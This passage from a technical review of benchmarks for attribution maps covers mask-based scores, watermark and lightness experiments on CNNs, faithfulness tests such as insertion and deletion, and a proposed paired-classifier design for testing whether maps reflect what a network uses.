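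The mask may also be wrong for whitened data. Whitening mixes some of the original first feature into the second, so the second feature's average now differs between the classes. Under the data-based definition, the second feature is now linked to the label and is no longer a suppressor, so a map should be free to highlight it. But the mask is still based on the original pixels, so highlighting that feature counts as an error. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that whitening can mix informative and uninformative parts of the data, which could make maps worse.

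Whitening can't correct the maps of an existing classifier either, because the classifier has to learn from the transformed images.

### Few other studies use both kinds of score

Few papers from outside Haufe's circle of co-authors appear to combine detection scores with transport cost. The 2023 comparison by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues combined transport cost with a measure of overlap. Among work from 2025 and 2026, *Winsor-CAM* (2025) uses a similar pair of measures. It evaluates a method related to Grad-CAM on photographs with hand-drawn outlines of objects, measuring both the overlap between the thresholded map and the outline and the distance between their centres of mass.

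The distance between centres is much easier to calculate than the transport cost and never exceeds it, but it can miss large errors. On the strip of ten pixels with true pixels 3 and 4, a map with half its importance on pixel 1 and half on pixel 6 has the same centre as the mask, so the distance is 0 while the transport cost is 2. Hand-drawn outlines also don't show whether the classifier used the object.

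Other recent work relies on detection scores. *SAIL* (2026) reports relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy for scans of the retina. Its mask covers all the retinal tissue, so a high score means that the importance lies on the retina, but not necessarily on signs of disease. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the pointing game and rank accuracy alongside several faithfulness tests.

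*WOMBAT* (2026) applies AUROC to molecule classifiers, using hand-built networks whose correct answers are known. The paper warns that an AUROC of 1 guarantees only that some threshold separates the important atoms from the rest. Users who don't know the correct answer may not find that threshold. Transport cost could also be computed for molecules, because the number of bonds between two atoms is a natural measure of distance.

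*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested a new attribution method on synthetic tabular data, where features have no spatial distance between them. Like *XAI-TRIS*, it found that no single method was best under all conditions. It recommends that automated modelling tools let users choose the attribution method and show them how accurate each one is, instead of fixing one by convention.

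## Does a high score show that a method reveals what the classifier uses?

Every detection or transport score compares a map with a mask, without using the classifier. A high score therefore doesn't show that the method reveals what the classifier uses. An accurate classifier must use the planted figure, but the method may have highlighted that figure for its sharp edges or bright pixels, as the Laplace filter did when it came first on some *XAI-TRIS* tasks.

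Most planted figures are both useful to the classifier and easy to see, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The table shows what an accurate map and an edge filter would each do.

| | Classifier uses the feature | Classifier ignores the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature stands out | Both highlight it | Only the edge filter highlights it |
| Feature blends in | Only the accurate map highlights it | Neither highlights it |

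A benchmark can distinguish between explanations for a high score only if it includes a case where they lead to different predictions. The watermark study comes close because it keeps a conspicuous feature the same while changing how useful that feature is for classification.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that LRP had highlighted a photographer's watermark in images classified by a network that told horses from cars. The watermark was more common in one class, and the case became a standard example of an attribution map exposing a shortcut. Clark and colleagues, in *Feature salience*, tested whether LRP would highlight such a watermark anyway.

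They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the data. In the 80/20 version, a watermark (a pale, translucent logo with lettering) covers part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the 50/50 version, it appears on half of each, so it doesn't help predict the label. The third version has no watermarks. For each version they trained 25 convolutional networks, using five splits of the data and five random starts.

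The next table gives the networks' AUROC, which here measures how well they separate dogs from cats and has nothing to do with maps.

| Training images | 80/20 test images | 50/50 test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50/50 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The 80/20 networks drop from 0.92 to 0.79 when the link between watermark and label disappears, so they use the watermark. The 50/50 networks do equally well on all three test sets.

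Clark and colleagues then took every test image with and without the watermark and computed maps with Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP, called LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. They measured the relative importance on the watermark (RIW):

RIW = (mean importance of a watermark pixel) / (mean importance of a pixel in the whole image)

RIW is IMA divided by the mask's share of the image, so an RIW of 1 means that the watermark's pixels get, on average, no more attribution than the average pixel in the image. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so an RIW of 2 corresponds to an IMA of 0.24.

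If the maps reflect what the networks learned, RIW should be clearly highest for the 80/20 networks. It should also be high for them when the watermark is missing, because the watermark always sits in the same place and an empty space there is evidence for "cat", just as the empty corner is informative in the LIN task.

Neither happened. These are the mean RIWs for cat pictures with the watermark, followed by the same pictures without it.

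| Method | 80/20 networks | 50/50 networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 / 1.11 | 1.72 / 1.03 | 2.44 / 1.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 0.99 | 3.18 / 1.13 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 / 1.06 | 1.36 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.24 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 / 1.07 | 1.79 / 1.07 | 1.79 / 1.07 |

Clark and colleagues summarised the results with R², the share of the variation in RIW that a factor explains. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark in the test image had an R² between 0.45 and 0.67, depending on the method. The choice between 80/20 and 50/50 training data had an R² of at most 0.03. Moving the watermark at random gave similar results.

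The figure of 0.03 excludes the networks trained without watermarks. Including them raises the R² for training to between 0.08 and 0.31, but this isn't evidence that the methods work, because they assigned the watermark the most importance in those networks.

### How much the watermark result proves

The R² of 0.03 understates the effect of training because half of the images in that calculation have no watermark. On those images, the RIW is close to 1 for every network, so they add variation that training could hardly explain. For watermarked images alone, the published means and standard errors imply an R² of roughly 0.11 for Integrated Gradients and 0.19 for LRP-αβ.

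These effects are still weak for someone trying to diagnose a network. Suppose a reader compares two Integrated Gradients maps of watermarked images, one from the 80/20 networks and one from the 50/50 networks, and picks the map with the higher RIW as the one that exposes a shortcut. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the reader would be right about 69% of the time, or 75% with LRP-αβ. These scores are averages over five networks, so maps from single networks would probably do worse. If networks trained without watermarks replaced the 50/50 networks, the reader would be right only about one time in ten with Integrated Gradients.

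A more serious difficulty is that Clark and colleagues had no network that they knew ignored the watermark. The 50/50 networks may use some of the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the animal underneath, which would make those pixels suppressors. The networks trained without watermarks drop in accuracy when one appears, from 0.90 to 0.85 on the 80/20 images, so the watermark does affect their output and a map that highlights it could be accurate.

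The maps' failure to highlight the missing watermark is harder to dismiss. The watermark's absence helps the 80/20 networks classify, yet the maps give the empty space almost average importance. Brandt and colleagues found the same weakness in their hand-built models.

### Inverted colours and changed lightness

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The pictures look the same to a person when displayed with the new encoding, and the networks were about as accurate as before. An edge filter's absolute output doesn't change either. But the watermark now lowered the importance of its area under Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and under Integrated Gradients for the 80/20 and 50/50 networks. It still raised the importance of its area under Deconvolution and LRP-αβ.

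The likely reason is that Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope of the output by the difference between each pixel and the starting image, which is all zeros by default. A pale watermark has high values under the normal code, so its multiplier is large, but under the inverted code both its values and its multiplier are near zero. LRP-ε behaves much the same way in networks of this kind. If this is right, the default starting image causes part of the watermark effect, and a better one could reduce the effect.

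The second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Clark and colleagues split each picture into hue, lightness and saturation, and treated the whole lightness channel as the feature of interest. They made three versions of the data. In the first, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the second, the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the third, they left lightness at a standard level. The AUROC of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images, a much larger drop than for the watermark.

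For these networks, a dark picture is as informative as a bright one, so an accurate method should give lightness extra importance in both. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. Only deconvolution, which many benchmarks rank poorly, showed the pattern expected of an accurate method. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright pictures for the networks that relied on lightness, and showed no such difference for the others.

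Both experiments used one general type of network and default settings for every method. The researchers controlled only the watermark and the lightness, so the cat or dog may have received even more importance in some pictures. They concede that they can't completely rule out that what the networks learned had an effect. Their results don't cover methods such as LIME that hide parts of the image. For the methods they tested, though, a bright watermark in a map is poor evidence that the network relies on the watermark.

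This also casts doubt on benchmark scores. Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions that stand out from the tissue may inflate the scores of any method that tends to highlight conspicuous structures.

### Asking the classifier directly

Faithfulness tests avoid the mask and run the classifier again on altered inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines faithfulness as whether an attribution reports what the model does, as opposed to what a person would do with the same input. Three tests are common:

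- Deletion replaces pixels with a fill value, starting with the most important, and records how quickly the class score falls.
- Insertion starts from an image made only of the fill value and restores the most important pixels first. The score should rise quickly.
- Sensitivity-N removes random sets of N features and checks whether the total importance of each set correlates with the change in output.

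Arras and colleagues' objection to unfamiliar, damaged images applies to all three. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much it matters. They set a network's weights by hand so that it detects the colours on a list, counts the pixels of each and returns the most common one. Every pixel of a coloured patch then affects the output equally, and the background doesn't affect it at all. They could also add channels that switch on when a pixel's colour isn't on the list and feed random signals into the later layers. This imitates how unpredictably a trained network behaves on strange inputs.

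They ranked the attribution methods by F1 against the designed answer. Then they computed the rank correlation between this ranking and the ranking from each faithfulness test.

| Network's response to unlisted colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Random signals | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

With the random signals, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the F1 ranking. The agreement was only 0.42 even without them, so strange inputs can't fully explain why the rankings differ.

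Some of the disagreement may come from F1. Zhang and colleagues scale each map so that its largest value is 1, then compute recall from the values themselves. Suppose the correct answer has 100 pixels, and a map assigns 1 to one of them, 0.2 to the other 99 and 0 to the background. Its precision is 1, but its recall is (1 + 99 × 0.2)/100, or 0.21, so its F1 is 0.34. Insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels, and here every correct pixel ranks above the background. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that all the errors come from the faithfulness test.

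Results from the same network support the explanation of the inverted colours. Its true background colour is a very dark grey, with a value of 20 out of 255 in each channel. Integrated Gradients failed Zhang and colleagues' test, which required an F1 of at least 0.5, when they started it from pure black, but passed when they started it from that grey.

### The fill value decides the winner

Later work found that faithfulness tests are unstable even without random signals. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with a standard ImageNet network. They changed only the fill value, using noise, single colours, local averages and other replacements, and the ranking of the methods changed with it.

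They prove that this happens even for a linear model. Suppose the weights are 1 and 3 and the input values are 5 and 1. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, which is 5 for the first feature and 3 for the second. Adding noise to a feature changes the output by its weight times the noise, so the same noise has three times as much effect on the second feature as on the first. The choice of fill therefore partly determines which method scores best. According to Picard and colleagues, Integrated Gradients, RISE and other methods that take the feature's value into account do best with a zero fill, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do best with added noise.

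Insertion gave more stable rankings, but for a bad reason. It starts from an image unlike any in the training data, and 80% of the score builds up while the image is still far from normal. The test therefore favours methods that make the image recognisable again in the fewest steps. Picard and colleagues found that none of the usual fills both removes information and keeps the image realistic. They propose generating, for each network, a fill that leaves its last internal features near zero.

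Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used a mask to judge the faithfulness tests themselves. They placed geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*, trained four networks to about 99% accuracy and compared each test's scores with the similarity between map and mask. The scores from Average Drop, a widely used test, agreed least with that similarity. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and measures the loss of confidence, so a map of all ones gets a perfect score without explaining anything. The scores from another test, ROAD, agreed more closely. ROAD removes the most important pixels in one run and the least important in another, fills the gaps from their surroundings and compares the results.

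But this comparison assumes that the mask matches what the network uses, and a network with 99% accuracy could still be using only a corner of the shape. In that case, a faithfulness test that gave a high score to a map of the corner alone would be correct, but the comparison would rate the test lower for it.

The tests also disagree with one another in ways that a better fill would not fix. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a model's score is 0.5 if feature A or feature B is present, plus 0.4 if C is present, and all three are present.

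| Feature marked important | Score with only this feature | Score without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Feature A best supports the prediction on its own, but removing feature C would weaken the prediction most. Both statements describe the model correctly. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that whoever picks a test should justify it by what the explanation is for. Haufe and colleagues note that without such a justification, developers can choose the metric on which their own method does best.

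### Do faithfulness tests reward the wrong features?

Haufe and colleagues also object that a method that highlights suppressors will look faithful, because removing a suppressor makes a classifier less accurate. Better fills and better-chosen tests would not resolve this more basic objection.

In their 2023 analysis of the noisy two-feature example, Wilming and colleagues calculated the size of this effect. They "removed" a feature by setting its weight to zero and measured the rise in squared error. For the suppressor, x2, the rise is

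α² × c² × s1²

where c and s1 are, as before, the noise correlation and the standard deviation of the noise in x1, and α is the classifier's weight on x1. With c = 0.8 and both standard deviations equal to 1, removing x1 raises the error by 1.12 and removing x2 raises it by 0.39. The suppressor gets about a quarter of the total importance.

Pattern gives x2 no importance, so it scores perfectly against a mask of label-related features but loses points on a faithfulness test, because x2 affects the classifier's output. A map of the classifier's weights does well on the faithfulness test but loses points against the mask. Anyone who sees only one of the two scores will draw the wrong conclusion about one of the methods.

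As with the choice of mask, the right test depends on the question. If the question is about the model, the faithfulness test should count x2, which fits Chen and colleagues' case for attributions that are "true to the model". Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses. But a high faithfulness score can't show that those features are linked to a disease. Testing whether a map describes the model also takes more than a mask of label-related features.

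The two kinds of test can therefore disagree when both work properly, so agreement between them is a poor standard for either.

### Better maps without better behaviour

Another way to study the link is to raise the mask score deliberately and see whether the classifier changes. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, did this with explanation-guided learning, which penalizes a network during training if its attribution maps deviate from a mask. Improving the maps is meant to make the network rely on better evidence.

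Their images show an item of clothing on a photographic background, and the network has to name the item. The training images also contain a shortcut, which can be a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matches the right class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. To find out what a network relies on, the researchers compared its accuracy on images with only the clothing and images with only the shortcut.

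They used the mask in two ways. They penalized some networks for importance outside the clothing, or for maps that differed from the mask. They trained others on extra images made by using the mask to keep or remove the clothing.

| How training used the mask | Largest average gain in IMA | Largest average gain in accuracy when the shortcut became random |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the attribution map | 14 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
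| Extra images made with the mask | More modest | 4.8 percentage points |

Penalising the maps improved them far more than it improved the classifier's behaviour. For the main results, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by the classifier's accuracy on images with random shortcuts. This should favour finding a gain in accuracy, so the small gain is stronger evidence that the behaviour improved little.

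A network can keep the penalty low and still use the shortcut because the penalty was based on the plain gradient, which measures only the effect of tiny changes. If the output barely responds to slight changes in the patch's colour but switches completely when the patch goes from red to blue, the gradient on the patch is near zero even though the network relies on the patch. The results fit this explanation, since the gains in IMA carried over more to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which also use gradients, than to LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image.

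Faithfulness scores didn't answer the question either. Dembinsky and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing pixels in both orders, most important first and least important first. In one case with the corner patch at 95%, combining all the training methods improved accuracy, reliance on the clothing and IMA, but the faithfulness scores fell. The researchers suggest that training had moved the maps towards the clothing further than it had moved the network. Before the extra training, maps that highlighted the patch could be highly faithful because the network used the patch, and their low agreement with the clothing mask came from that fault in the network.

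The study shows that IMA can rise substantially while the evidence behind the predictions hardly changes. But the training of these networks involved the attribution maps, which isn't the case in most benchmarks, so the study doesn't show that ordinary benchmark scores are misleading.

### Two classifiers, one image

The most direct way to separate the explanations is to keep the images the same and change the classifier. Suppose every image contains one shape on the left and one on the right, and each can be a T or an L. The researcher trains network A on labels that depend only on the left shape and network B on labels that depend only on the right one. By symmetry, the tasks are equally hard. With white noise in the background there are no suppressors, so neither network can improve its predictions by using the shape that doesn't determine its labels.

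To check that a network ignores the shape it is supposed to ignore, the researcher should swap that shape for another. If the output changes, the network needs more training. The benchmark should include only pairs of networks that are equally accurate and respond correctly to swaps.

Both networks then receive the same image. A map made without looking at the network must be the same for both, so it can't be right about both. The following score uses this fact:

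contrast = average over A and B of (score against the network's own mask − score against the other network's mask)

The contrast is exactly zero for any map that ignores the network, because the gain on one network cancels the loss on the other. This holds for AUROC, IMA and the transport score.

Suppose an edge filter puts 40% of its importance on each of two shapes, and an attribution method puts 80% on the shape that the network uses and 10% on the other. A benchmark with both shapes in the mask gives them similar IMAs, 0.80 for the filter and 0.90 for the method. Their contrasts, the share on the used shape minus the share on the other, are 0 and 0.70.

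Yang and Kim's 2019 benchmark already compared maps between models that had learned to rely on different features. Adebayo and colleagues' related test with random weights checks only whether a map changes, whereas a matched pair also shows where the importance should go.

The researcher could then vary visibility separately, either by making the ignored shape brighter than the useful one or, as Clark and colleagues recommend, by planting informative features that match the statistics of their surroundings. If the contrast falls as the ignored shape gets brighter, the method is partly responding to brightness. Repeating the test with inverted colour values would show how much of this effect comes from the starting image.

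Building the two networks by hand would remove the remaining doubt about what each one uses. With colour-counting networks like the one in *AttributionLab*, the researcher could set the weights for one colour to zero in network A and for another colour in network B. Trained pairs would still be necessary, since a method may behave differently on them.

The design works best for features that occupy separate parts of the image. A tint over the whole picture also covers the object, so two pixel masks can't separate them. Dembinsky and colleagues had the same problem with their tinted images, where masking the background left the tint on the clothing.
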